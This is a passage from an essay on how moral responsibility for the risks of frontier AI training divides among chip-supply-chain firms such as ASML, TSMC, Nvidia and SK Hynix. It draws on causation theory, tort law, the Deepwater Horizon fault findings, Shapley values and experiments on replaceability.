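Kaiserman rejects both the pie and Zimmerman's conclusion about Hardy Victim. On his account, events together cause an effect if they are jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and no smaller group of them is. In Victim, each bullet passes this test by itself, so the death has two complete causes and each assassin is fully responsible. In Hardy Victim, only the two bullets together pass, so the death has one complete cause. Each assassin contributed part of that cause, much as co-authors each contribute to a book, and Kaiserman infers that each is only partly responsible.

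He thus holds redundant killers more responsible than necessary ones. The game-show participants tended to do the opposite, and a measure of responsibility by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern also assigns more responsibility to necessary contributors.

Kaiserman disagrees with Zimmerman about what "in the circumstances" covers. Even a lone assassin's bullet is sufficient for a death only if we hold fixed the absence of a vest that might have stopped it. Kaiserman calls such facts background conditions, and thinks that when there are two assassins, we should not treat the other assassin's shot as one of them. Whether that shot is a person's act makes no difference to either view. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself, Kaiserman would still hold the first assassin only partly responsible, and Zimmerman would still hold him fully responsible.

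Drawing on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, Kaiserman argues that when we assign responsibility, we tend to treat whatever is *normal* as background and hold it fixed. "Normal" can mean statistically typical, working as designed, or permitted by some set of norms. Suppose someone negligently leaves a paddock open, a horse bolts, and a man injures himself chasing it. If chasing the horse was normal and proper, we treat the chase as background and hold the negligent person fully responsible for the injury. By the same reasoning, a reckless driver is fully responsible if a passenger who fears for his life jumps from the car and breaks a leg.

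In another of Kaiserman's cases, someone lights the fuse of a bomb outside a victim's house, but the fuse fizzles out. A passing enemy of the victim relights it, and the bomb kills the victim. The first person is less responsible than if the fuse had burned down the first time, because lighting it was not enough in the circumstances to kill the victim. Kaiserman thinks the first person would also be less responsible, for similar reasons, if lightning had relit the fuse.

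This account brings back the problem of the million grains of sand. No grain is enough to kill without the others, so on this account each person who drops one is hardly responsible for the death. Two murderers could likewise lower their responsibility by choosing guns so weak that it takes both to kill. Kaiserman can say that responsibility for an outcome differs from blameworthiness, and he allows that an assassin in Hardy Victim may be as blameworthy as a lone one. But those assassins don't know that the target is hardy, so each presumably believes that his own bullet will be enough. The sand-droppers and the suppliers know that their own contributions won't be enough.

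### TSMC's production, seen from ASML

Kaiserman's distinction matters for ASML because a lithography machine contributes nothing to frontier training until a company such as TSMC uses it to make chips. ASML is only partly responsible if TSMC's production is a further cause, but if that production is part of the background, it does not reduce ASML's responsibility.

TSMC's production is normal in most senses of the word, unlike the act of a passer-by who relights a fuse. Chipmakers that buy a lithography machine nearly always use it to print wafers, which is what ASML designs it to do.

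However, the same machines can print processors for phones and PCs. Anyone would expect TSMC to run the machines, but it chooses to use them for accelerators, and it has reasonable alternatives that the passenger in the careering car did not have. The date of sale may matter. If ASML sold a machine when accelerators were a small part of TSMC's business, the machine could contribute to frontier training only after TSMC made a later, less predictable decision. That decision is much easier to predict for a machine ASML sells in 2026.

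We are assuming that the training is wrongful, so if TSMC knows enough to share in the wrong, its production for that purpose is morally improper, even though it is typical and as designed. Kaiserman lists these senses of "normal" without saying which prevails when they conflict. If the moral sense prevails, TSMC's production counts as a further cause because it is wrong, and ASML is less responsible than it would have been if TSMC had done nothing improper. That is awkward for a theory meant to stop one agent's guilt from reducing another's responsibility. Kaiserman can reply that norms only determine which causal claim we are making, and that whether the claim is true depends on causal facts. This reply keeps his view consistent with Individualism, but ASML would still be less responsible because its customer acted wrongly.

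A third possibility is to go by time. When SK Hynix delivers its memory, ASML's machines are already in the factory, and SK Hynix can no more change that than an assassin can change what his victim is wearing. When ASML sells a machine, the later steps are still open. Leaving aside the AI company's own decision to train, the three readings have these results:

| Treatment of the other suppliers' acts | ASML, early in the chain | SK Hynix, late in the chain |
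|---|---|---|
| All are background | Fully responsible | Fully responsible |
| All are further causes | Partly responsible | Partly responsible |
| Earlier acts are background, later acts are further causes | Partly responsible | Fully responsible, or nearly so |

For machines sold today, the first reading seems the most reasonable. ASML makes a product that has no use without a chipmaker and sells it to chipmakers such as TSMC, whereas the assassins in Hardy Victim merely happen to act alongside each other. On this reading, Kaiserman's own method gives Zimmerman's result for the suppliers, though not for the assassins.

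Competition at one stage would not change much on the second reading. Samsung's memory is redundant given SK Hynix's, but neither company's memory can be used to train a model without the lithography, the wafers and the designs. No memory maker's contribution is a complete cause, as each bullet is in Victim, so Kaiserman would not have to hold the memory makers fully responsible merely because there are three of them.

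The AI company's decision raises the same question more sharply, since its training is the act assumed to be wrong. Someone else's free decision does not necessarily relieve the suppliers of responsibility. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that a person can be "fully (but not necessarily solely) blameworthy" for another's free act if she intentionally creates the conditions for it in a way that causes it. This fits Nvidia, which designs accelerators so that its customers can train models on them, better than ASML, whose machines have many other uses.

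### Does the view produce too much blame?

If each of the four suppliers is fully responsible, blame seems to multiply. Suppose a regulator split the imaginary company that does everything into the four suppliers. Four companies would then be fully responsible instead of one, although the risk had not grown.

The list of responsible parties might not stop at four, either. Carpenter (1935), in *Concurrent Causation*, points out that the inventor of a machine is legally a cause in fact of every injury that would not have happened without the invention. By that standard, the inventors of the laser are a cause of frontier training. Carpenter adds that a cause in fact is liable only if the other elements of liability are present, and a defender of full responsibility can set a similar limit. The laser's inventors could not have foreseen frontier training, so they would not have been responsible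 for its risks even if they had brought it about alone.

Assigning full responsibility more than once is less worrying than it looks. If two partners commit a murder and a court gives each a full sentence, neither can complain that one death has led to two punishments, because each sentence is for what that person did. Likewise, we can tell TSMC that it should have refused to take part and then tell Nvidia the same, because blaming TSMC doesn't reduce the blame Nvidia deserves. Derek Parfit's rescue cases raise the separate question of whether a supplier should count the entire risk as its own effect when it decides whether to sell.

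Compensation is different, because four fully responsible suppliers would together still owe the victims no more than the loss. The law has long had a rule for this, *joint and several liability*, which applies when nobody can split an injury into parts caused by different defendants. A death is indivisible in this sense, but dents that two drivers leave in opposite ends of a parked car are not.

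Under this rule, victims who had lost $100 million could claim all of it from TSMC alone. Once TSMC had paid, the other suppliers would owe the victims nothing, and TSMC could ask them to reimburse it for their shares. If SK Hynix were bankrupt, the remaining suppliers, not the victims, would have to cover its share.

The Supreme Court of California kept joint and several liability in 1978, although it had recently begun to compare the fault of negligent defendants with that of negligent victims. It held that each defendant whose negligence is a proximate cause (roughly, a cause close enough for legal liability) of an indivisible injury remains liable for all compensable damages. Justice Tobriner explained in a later case that the defendants then divide the liability among themselves by comparing their fault.

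One of the majority's reasons in *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* resembles Zimmerman's argument. The majority reasoned that being able to compare defendants' fault does not make the injury divisible, because each defendant's negligence is still a proximate cause of all of it. A dissenting judge objected that a negligent victim is also a proximate cause of the whole injury, so if causing the whole meant paying for the whole, careless victims would recover nothing. This objection has some force against the legal rule. It is weaker against the moral view, on which a careless victim and a careless defendant can both be fully responsible, because nobody has to divide any money between them.

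In *Edmonds v. Compagnie Generale Transatlantique* (1979), a jury attributed 10 per cent of the negligence behind a dock worker's injury to the worker, 70 per cent to his employer and 20 per cent to the shipowner. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed that a shipowner may have to pay all the damages not due to the worker's own negligence. The shipowner could therefore owe 90 per cent of the damages with 20 per cent of the fault.

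Such rules are weak evidence that each defendant is fully responsible morally, because they also serve to make sure that victims are paid. The Supreme Court of Canada gave that purpose as its reason for a related rule in *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), that a wrongdoer gets no discount when innocent causes also helped to produce the harm. Alexi's *What is the test for apportioning damages between tortious causes and non-tortious causes?* quotes the case at second hand. Legislation can also change the rules. Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* describes Proposition 51, which in 1986 tied each Californian defendant's liability for non-economic damages, such as pain, to its share of the fault. It would be strange to think that Proposition 51 also made anyone less responsible morally. The law does establish that several parties can each owe the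 whole without the victim collecting more than the loss.

### The Deepwater Horizon percentages

Courts do sometimes put exact figures on companies' shares. In April 2010 a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas) on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven men and started a spill that lasted 87 days. BP held the main lease on the well and directed the drilling, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton did the cementing and helped to monitor the well. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), Judge Barbier attributed 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. (Gantman and colleagues mistakenly give the 30 per cent to Halliburton.)

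These percentages do not reflect necessity. The rig had a blowout preventer on the seabed, which should have sealed the well automatically. Transocean's policy was to replace the batteries in the device's controls every year, but it had not replaced one of them since November 2007. It had also failed to find a wiring fault in another part. The judge found that a working device would not have prevented the explosions but would probably have prevented the spill. He reached a similar conclusion about the captain's failure to disconnect the rig in time. Transocean's failures were therefore probably necessary for the spill, as were BP's, yet BP's percentage is more than twice as large.

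The judge based the shares mostly on fault. BP had been reckless and Transocean only negligent. BP had time to consider its choices, while Transocean's crew had minutes to deal with a rapidly worsening emergency. BP also contributed to most of Transocean's mistakes. The judge gave some weight to causation too, because BP had set the catastrophe in motion, whereas Transocean's part was largely a failure to stop it. He called Halliburton's conduct over the cement egregious but assigned no fault for it, because he found that the unstable cement had not caused the blowout. Halliburton's 3 per cent is for its part in failing to notice warning signs in the well.

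The percentages also don't determine who finally pays. Transocean was liable to the United States for the cost of removing oil, but the judge upheld a contract in which BP had agreed to indemnify it. The contract moved that cost to BP but didn't change the fact that Transocean had neglected the battery.

Someone who believes in full responsibility can accept all of this. The judge expressed fault as a percentage of total liability, so his figures had to add up to 100 percent whatever he thought about moral responsibility. BP could also be more blameworthy than Transocean even if both were fully responsible, because a company that caused a spill alone through recklessness would be more blameworthy than one that did so through negligence.

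A court that treated the hardware suppliers in the same way would ask what each knew, how long it had to think and whether it influenced the others' decisions. The months TSMC's chief executive spent checking the demand for AI would be relevant evidence. ASML's lack of competitors would matter much less, unless it gave ASML some influence over what its customers did.

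## Equal shares

ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and SK Hynix could be equally responsible for the added risk, as Zimmerman holds, without each being as responsible as a lone culprit would be. Perhaps they share a single responsibility, and each bears a quarter of it.

Suppose, as before, that all four suppliers are necessary for the training. A lithography machine is much larger and more expensive than a stack of memory, but the training could not have happened without either. The argument for equal shares is that the causal structure therefore seems to give no reason to assign one supplier more responsibility than another.

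This argument overlooks the order of events, which is part of the causal structure. ASML's sale can prompt TSMC to expand a factory, but TSMC's later production can't have prompted the sale. The argument must therefore also assume that a supplier's place in the chain doesn't affect its responsibility, which is plausible but not obvious. Kaiserman's account, for example, could make SK Hynix more responsible than ASML simply because SK Hynix delivers last.

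The argument also establishes only that the four suppliers are equally responsible, which would be true whether each had a degree of responsibility of 1 or of a quarter. To conclude that each has a quarter, one must add the assumption that their shares make up a fixed total.

### Four suppliers in twenty-four orders

The best-known rule for dividing a fixed total is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for games in which players can gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If contributors join a group one at a time, each adds some amount to what the group can produce. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders in which the contributors could join.

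If the whole added risk counts as 1, the four suppliers together produce 1 and any smaller group produces 0, because a missing stage prevents the training. So when the suppliers join one at a time, the first three add nothing and the last adds the full 1. They can join in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. ASML comes last in six of these, since the other three can join before it in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. Its Shapley value is therefore 6/24, or one quarter, and the same is true of each of the others. If frontier training raised the probability of catastrophe from 1 to 3 per cent, each supplier's share of the increase would be half a percentage point.

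These orders are imaginary. ASML really comes first every time, so it may seem odd to average over histories in which it comes last. The usual defence is that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists by name:

- *Efficiency*: the portions add up to what the whole group produces.
- *Symmetry*: two contributors get equal portions if they would add the same amount to any group that contains neither of them.
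- *Null player*: a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if we combine two games by adding up what each group produces in them, a contributor's portion is the sum of its portions in the separate games. For example, ASML's portion of the risk from two training runs is its portion for the first plus its portion for the second.

Shapley's original list, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, has only three axioms, because his efficiency axiom also covers null players.

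When there are four necessary suppliers, two of the axioms are enough to determine their shares. Symmetry makes the shares equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each share must be a quarter. The other axioms matter in more complicated cases, such as a stage with several suppliers who can substitute for each other.

### Why the portions should add up

Defenders of full responsibility reject the efficiency axiom, which requires the shares to add up to one, but they can keep the other three axioms. For example, one rule gives each contributor the difference between what the whole group produces and what it would have produced without that contributor. This rule treats equals equally, gives null players nothing and is additive. It assigns each of the four suppliers 1 − 0 = 1, which is full responsibility. It assigns redundant contributors nothing, so few defenders of full responsibility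 would want to use it everywhere. Among necessary contributors, the choice between a quarter each and full responsibility for each depends only on whether one accepts efficiency.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a whole group's blame among its members. They first determine how blameworthy the group is, based on how far its members could have lowered the probability of the bad outcome by acting together and what they would have had to give up to do so.

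In the suppliers' case, any one of the four could have prevented as much by refusing as all four together. This reverses the earlier calculation, because the first supplier to join now adds everything. But each supplier comes first in six of the 24 orders, so each share is again a quarter.

Each supplier's share is a quarter only if refusing would have been equally costly for all four. Suppose refusing would have cost ASML, Nvidia and SK Hynix nothing, but would have cost TSMC so much that Friedenberg and Halpern's formula, applied to each supplier by itself, makes TSMC half as blameworthy as each of the others. TSMC's share then falls to 12.5 per cent, and each of the others bears about 29 per cent. The group's total blame doesn't change, because a member who could refuse at no cost could have done so. In Friedenberg and Halpern's own example, a committee fails to pass a good bill. If changing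 her vote would have cost one member a quarter as much, her blame rises from about 0.07 to 0.12, while the committee's stays at about 0.39. So even if we accept all the axioms, suppliers with symmetrical causal roles may not be equally to blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern adopt the efficiency axiom because they set out to divide a group's blame among its members. They show how to divide blame if it is divisible, but not that it is divisible. They acknowledge that the philosopher Cooper, who wrote about collective responsibility in 1968, would probably reject the axiom. Cooper compares a group's wrongdoing to a stew, whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine. No ingredient accounts for a specific amount of the flavour, and likewise members may have no specific shares of the group's blame. This objection also threatens full responsibility, since it casts doubt on whether each supplier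 has a degree of blame at all.

### Credit for shared achievements

A more practical argument for efficiency comes from charitable giving. Donors often take credit for the whole difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Sempere argues in *Shapley values* that this leads them to choose badly. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need one donation each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to P, each can claim all 15 units, since P needed both of them. That looks better than the 10 units either could claim for Q or R, but Q and R together do 20 units of good. The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob 7.5 units each for funding P and 10 each for funding Q and R, so it favors the better choice for both of them.

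In Sempere's example, the donors to P claim 30 units of good between them when only 15 exist. The donors' method can also assign too little credit. It gives Newton and Leibniz none for calculus, because each would have invented it without the other.

According to Sempere, another advantage of the Shapley value is that it doesn't depend on who acts first. If it did, Alice could wait until Bob had paid for half of P, treat his payment as given, and claim all 15 units for herself. Suppliers trying to avoid blame would instead have a reason to act early, because ASML could then say that its machines were harmless until SK Hynix delivered the memory. Under the Shapley value, ASML's share of the blame is the same whichever company acts first.

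Critics reply that the Shapley value can lead to bad choices. If Bob has already paid for half of P and can't get his money back, Alice should complete P, which adds 15 units, rather than fund Q, which adds 10. But her Shapley share is 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, so comparing shares would lead her to fund Q. The discussion under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later essay in favour of Shapley values, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that people use them only while the others' decisions are still open. The essay's author agrees. Once Bob's payment is fixed, Alice is the only one deciding, so her Shapley value is just the difference she makes.

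Another critic in that discussion imagines three groups that could each attempt the same project. Success is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding. The expected net value is 2 with either one or two attempts, but falls to 1 with three. Each group's Shapley value is still positive when all three take part, at one third. If every group takes part whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three will do so, and one will waste its money. A defender can answer that the groups should compare their Shapley values with those of their other options, but this helps only if those options are good.

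A third participant suggested using Shapley values to assign credit but not to make decisions. The author eventually conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited the essay.

This concession leaves efficiency with little support as a claim about responsibility. Sempere's best argument for it, that donors choose better when their claims add up to the good they actually do, is about whether to fund P, which is a different question from how responsible someone is for having funded it. The claims of 30 units are misleading only if somebody adds them together, and defenders of full responsibility say that adding up degrees of responsibility is a mistake.

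### Effects that nobody produces alone

If responsibility does have a fixed total, why should contributors split equally an effect that none of them would have produced alone? Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, examines this problem for two causes that occur one after the other, such as two advertisements seen by the same customer. He separates the effects that each cause has by itself from those that the two produce jointly. He argues that a principled division must credit each cause with its individual effects but may split the joint effects in any proportion.

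Weitze also derives this conclusion from four properties that he thinks any such division should have:

- If outcomes add up or change scale, the credit does too.
- A cause that could have no effect gets no credit.
- A cause that always helps never gets negative credit.
- Credit for prompting the second cause must be consistent with blame for preventing it.

He proves that a division has all four properties exactly when it gives each cause its individual effects plus some fraction, from none to all, of each joint effect.

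If the two causes are ASML's machines and TSMC's production, and the other inputs are already in place, neither cause would have led to frontier training without the other, so the whole added risk is a joint effect. An equal split satisfies Weitze's properties, but so does assigning the whole effect to either company. He recommends that researchers report the full range of permissible answers, which here is 0 to 100 per cent for each company.

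This result is consistent with the uniqueness of the Shapley value because Weitze's properties do not include symmetry, the requirement that equals be treated equally. If we add symmetry, ASML and TSMC get half each, so the equal split depends on that requirement as well as on the causal facts. His theorem covers only two causes, but four necessary suppliers raise the same problem, since none has any effect without the others. The philosopher Elliott Sober has a related doubt about whether interacting causes have separate contributions at all.

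Weitze also finds more than one way to apply the Shapley value when one cause prompts another. Suppose one advertisement leads someone to watch a second, and only the second persuades her to buy. One version of the value gives the second advertisement all the credit, and another gives each advertisement half. The choice between versions doesn't matter for necessary suppliers, because when neither of two causes can achieve anything without the other, both versions give each of them half, even if the first prompted the second.

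### The length of the list

Anyone who divides responsibility equally must decide how many contributors there are. Four is a convenient number for AI hardware, but others are also reasonable. ASML can't build its EUV machines without mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. If Zeiss is also irreplaceable, there are five necessary contributors, and each one's share falls to one fifth. Suppose instead that Nvidia had bought SK Hynix before either supplied any of the hardware. There would be three contributors, and the combined share of Nvidia and SK Hynix would be one third instead of one half, even if the merged company supplied the same designs and memory.

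| Contributors on the list | Number | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, TSMC, Nvidia, SK Hynix | 4 | 25% |
| The same four and Zeiss | 5 | 20% |
| ASML, TSMC, Nvidia merged with SK Hynix | 3 | 33% |
| The original four, a power company, a cloud company and the AI company | 7 | 14% |

TSMC does the same thing in every row. The last row is also strange because the AI company, whose training is the act assumed to be wrong, bears no more responsibility than the firm that sells it electricity.

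The size of a share matters to anyone who wants to know whether TSMC bears serious responsibility or hardly any. With a hundred necessary contributors, TSMC would bear 1 per cent. A defender of equal shares might answer that only the ratios matter, and that a longer list reduces every share by the same proportion, so ASML and TSMC are equally responsible whether each has a quarter or a seventh. But mergers change the ratios. Before the merger, Nvidia and SK Hynix together bear twice as much responsibility as ASML, and afterwards the merged company bears the same amount as ASML.

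Sempere points out the same problem in his own proposal. In an invented example, the government of an Indian state of 10 million people vaccinates 30 per cent of them. A charity then sends reminders, which raise the figure to 35 per cent. If the government counts as one agent, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, half of the increase. If the government consists of ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, though it sent the same reminders. A footnote to *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* likewise says that the Shapley value is unique only once we have decided whether to allocate credit to groups or to individuals.

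ASML might deserve two shares if its EUV machines were necessary for both the logic dies and the HBM, but they are not strictly necessary for HBM. Micron made its HBM3E, the generation of memory that the B300 uses, without EUV. SK Hynix and Samsung use EUV for some layers of their recent memory chips, and SK Hynix would have had to redesign its process to do without it.

Even if all HBM needed EUV, ASML's Shapley value would still be a quarter. There would already be no training without ASML, so needing it for memory too would not make the loss any greater. ASML gets a double share only if we count lithography for logic and lithography for memory as separate contributors, in which case it gets two fifths and the other three suppliers get one fifth each.

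### Stages, decisions and purposes

The simplest way to set the number of shares is to count stages of production instead of firms. Mergers then wouldn't change the shares. If Nvidia bought SK Hynix, the merged company would be responsible for two of the four stages and bear half the responsibility, as the two firms did together before. Zeiss's mirrors would belong to the lithography stage, so including Zeiss wouldn't reduce TSMC's share.

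However, the technology doesn't determine how many stages there are. TSMC, which does much of the packaging, has two fifths of the responsibility if packaging is a separate stage, but one quarter if it is the end of fabrication. Stages also aren't agents, so someone would still have to divide each stage's portion among its firms. Giving the merged company two portions also requires replacing the ordinary Shapley value with a weighted version, in which some contributors count for more than others. The symmetry axiom then no longer determines the shares, and somebody has to justify the weights.

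Counting independent decisions seems closer to what matters morally, because agents can answer for their decisions. It also makes the effect of a merger less strange, since two companies that could each have refused become one company with one chance to refuse. But decisions are at least as hard to count as stages. If TSMC had a five-member board that could approve the sale of wafers for accelerators only unanimously, TSMC would make five necessary decisions and the other three companies would make one each. TSMC's people would then bear five eighths of the responsibility, but they would bear only a quarter if the chief executive made the same choice alone.

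One could also shorten the list by including only those who knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrongful risk. This sensibly removes the inventors of the laser, and perhaps the power company. But it makes each supplier's share depend on what the others know. Suppose Zeiss at first cannot know how anyone uses the chips made with its mirrors, and then learns that these uses endanger people. If it continues to supply the mirrors, it joins the list, and ASML's share of the responsibility for later training falls from a quarter to a fifth. Yet ASML does not seem less responsible just because its supplier has learned of the danger.

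The most defensible reply is that the purpose of the division determines the list. A court can split a bill equally among the four defendants before it, and a regulator can limit its list to companies within its jurisdiction. These are good reasons to use a particular list, and they explain why equal division works well enough for restaurant bills, where everyone knows who ate. But "TSMC bears a quarter" then means only a quarter of whatever these four companies bear together. It doesn't specify that total, and another court with five defendants could truthfully say that TSMC bears a fifth.

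## Shares weighted by how hard a contributor is to replace

An equal division gives ASML and SK Hynix the same share if frontier training needed both. Suppose Samsung had an idle factory and could have made the memory if SK Hynix had refused, but nobody could have replaced ASML. ASML then bears more responsibility than SK Hynix on the third view, because suppliers that are harder to replace bear larger shares.

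*Replaceability* is the probability that someone else would have supplied the same input in time if this supplier had not. It can differ between two suppliers even when the training needed both. If we remove either SK Hynix's memory or ASML's machines and leave everyone else's actions unchanged, the training fails. The two suppliers differ only when we consider how other firms would have reacted. If there was an 80 per cent chance that Samsung would have supplied the memory in time, there was a 20 per cent chance that the training depended on SK Hynix. The but-for test requires a yes or no answer about what Samsung would have done, but we can use replaceability when we don't know the answer.

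The simplest way to get shares is to give each supplier a weight of one minus its replaceability and divide each weight by the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that replaceability is 0.1 for ASML, 0.2 for TSMC, 0.8 for Nvidia and 0.9 for SK Hynix. The weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 2, so the shares are 45, 40, 10 and 5 per cent.

### A village of shipbuilders

In the film *Ocean's 8*, a gang needs a hacker and a pickpocket for a robbery. The gang could easily replace the pickpocket but not the hacker. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) suggest in *If not me, then who?* that the hacker therefore deserves more credit, even though both are necessary. Baseball's Wins Above Replacement statistic uses the same idea, comparing a player with the substitute a team could have found.

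To test whether people judge this way, the two psychologists invented villages where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Craftspeople are often busy, so a village may have to ask several before one agrees. If a village with four carpenters, four blacksmiths and two tailors builds a ship, the three who help do equally necessary jobs, but the village could have asked three other carpenters and only one other tailor.

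To work out the carpenter's replaceability, suppose that he had said no and the village had asked the others in turn. The ship would have failed only if all of them had refused. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first would have agreed, *p*₂ the chance for the second, and so on, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

In the first experiment, 50 online participants rated how responsible each craftsperson was for a ship, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each contributor had between zero and three possible replacements, and the instructions stressed that all three contributors had played an equal role. The average ratings closely followed the formula 87.9 − 28.4 × replaceability, if each replacement had a 40 per cent chance of agreeing. A chance of 50 per cent makes the arithmetic easier and changes the results only a little:

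| Possible replacements | Replaceability at 50% each | Predicted rating | Predicted rating at 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| One | 0.5 | 74 | 77 |
| Two | 0.75 | 67 | 70 |
| Three | 0.875 | 63 | 66 |

The first available replacement lowers the rating most, because each additional one matters only if all the earlier ones refuse. But even a contributor whom the village could certainly have replaced would score about 60, so the participants reduced a replaceable person's responsibility but did not come close to removing it.

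In their second experiment, Wu and Gerstenberg tested a simpler explanation for these results, that people assign less responsibility whenever they see a larger crowd, without imagining anyone stepping in. They showed a new group of participants how busy each possible replacement was. A craftsperson with four mostly free replacements received an average responsibility rating of 63.3, and one with four busy replacements received 69.5. Someone who only counted replacements would have rated both the same.

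The third experiment, with Stanford undergraduates, also varied how busy the actual contributor had been beforehand. According to an older theory, counterfactual potency, people hold someone more responsible the easier it is to imagine that person not acting. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that this would, oddly, make a killer who wavers more responsible than one who never had doubts. The students tended, if anything, to give more responsibility to contributors who had been likely to help all along, though for craftspeople the effect was too uncertain to rule out zero. If the students are right, ASML can't defend itself by saying it was always going to sell its machines.

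| Experiment (50 people judging craftspeople in each) | Fitted rating (*r* is replaceability) | Participants whom a replacement model fitted best | Participants whom an equal-responsibility model fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of replacements | 87.9 − 28.4*r* | 32 | 18 |
| 2. Number and availability | 76.9 − 13.0*r* | 33 | 17 |
| 3. The contributor's availability too | 74.9 − 15.6*r* + 6.6 × contributor's availability | 30 | 10 |

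(Counterfactual potency was the best fit for the other ten students. The 33 people in the second row include seven whose ratings depended only on the number of replacements.)

Most participants thus took replacements into account, but in the later experiments even a completely replaceable contributor would have lost only about 15 points. A substantial minority disagreed that replacements should matter at all. One of them explained that the three professions shared the success equally, "regardless of how many people were available".

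It is also doubtful that these people were judging moral responsibility. In each experiment, another 50 participants rated gears in a machine instead of craftspeople, with spare gears as the replacements. Replaceability lowered the gears' ratings too, and by a larger amount (41.9 points in the first experiment). A gear can't be morally responsible, so those participants must have taken "responsible" to mean something like "causally important", and the people who rated carpenters may have done the same. Wu and Gerstenberg themselves say that their model is about causal responsibility.

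The ships in these experiments all succeeded. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad outcomes, with people blaming someone less the more likely it is that another person would have done the same. They think this could explain why participants in Gantman and colleagues' oil-spill study blamed the company that made the decisions more than the one that installed the rig, since a decision-maker can usually find another contractor. But people may also simply blame decision-makers more. Wu and Gerstenberg's other evidence comes from experiments in which participants could earn money by doing harm.

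### From carpenters to chipmakers

If we put the invented figures for the four suppliers into the formula from the first experiment, ASML scores about 85, TSMC 82, Nvidia 65 and SK Hynix 62. The participants rated each contributor separately, and their ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. If we convert the scores into shares anyway, we get 29, 28, 22 and 21 per cent, which is much closer to equal division than the simple rule's 45, 40, 10 and 5 per cent. People's judgements therefore support only a mild version of the view.

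The replaceability formula also needs care outside the village, because it multiplies the chances that each replacement would have refused, which is correct only if those chances are independent. Suppose three firms each had a 50 per cent chance of being able to replace ASML. The formula gives ASML a replaceability of 87.5 per cent. But if all three would have needed Zeiss's mirrors, and the 50 per cent is the chance that Zeiss would have sold them, the three firms would have succeeded or failed together. ASML's replaceability is then only 50 per cent, however many such rivals there are.

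Replacements may also do a worse job, as Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge. Suppose Samsung would certainly have made accelerator dies if TSMC had refused, but only enough for a smaller training run with half the added risk. TSMC's replaceability is then 1 if we ask whether any training would have happened. But half the added risk still depended on TSMC, so it makes more sense to weight TSMC by the part of the risk its refusal would have prevented.

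How hard ASML is to replace depends on when the training run takes place, as does whether ASML is necessary. A rival that has already sold everything it can make cannot replace another supplier in the short run.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Sellers of dangerous goods often appeal to their own replaceability. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives the example of Boris Johnson, Britain's foreign secretary in 2016. When members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia that year, Johnson replied that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place. He added that they would have fewer scruples, which is a different argument. If that is true, selling the weapons makes things better than refusing would, so the seller has a justification and doesn't need an excuse. The bare claim that someone else would have sold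 them shows at most that selling made things no worse.

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tried to measure the effect of such reasoning in 2013, in an experiment where people could earn money by agreeing to the killing of a healthy mouse. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) reports that 45.9 per cent of those who decided alone accepted €10 for it. Other participants bargained over how to divide €20, and a mouse was killed for each deal. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers (figures from Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*), 75.9 per cent of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk and Szech explain this partly by the thought that someone else will trade if I don't. Szech adds that markets make little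 difference when the goods are morally neutral, because then nobody needs an excuse.

However, sellers were also more willing than people who decided alone to accept €10 or less in a version of the market with just one seller and one buyer. Either trader could have saved the mouse by refusing, so neither could truthfully say that someone else would have made the deal. Something other than replaceability must have made these sellers more willing. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone had decided once, while the traders had played ten rounds. They ran a similar experiment in which participants could take money by giving up a donation for a leprosy patient's surgery, and tested both the market and the individual decision with one round and with ten. They found the original difference again, but traced it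 to the repetition and not to the market.

Falk, Neuber and Szech's later experiment avoids this problem, because everyone decided once. Of 124 people who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0 per cent took €10 and let it die. Another 128 people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person could take €10, but if anyone did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 per cent took the money, and every mouse died. Participants who thought at least one other person in their group would probably take the money were much more willing to take it themselves.

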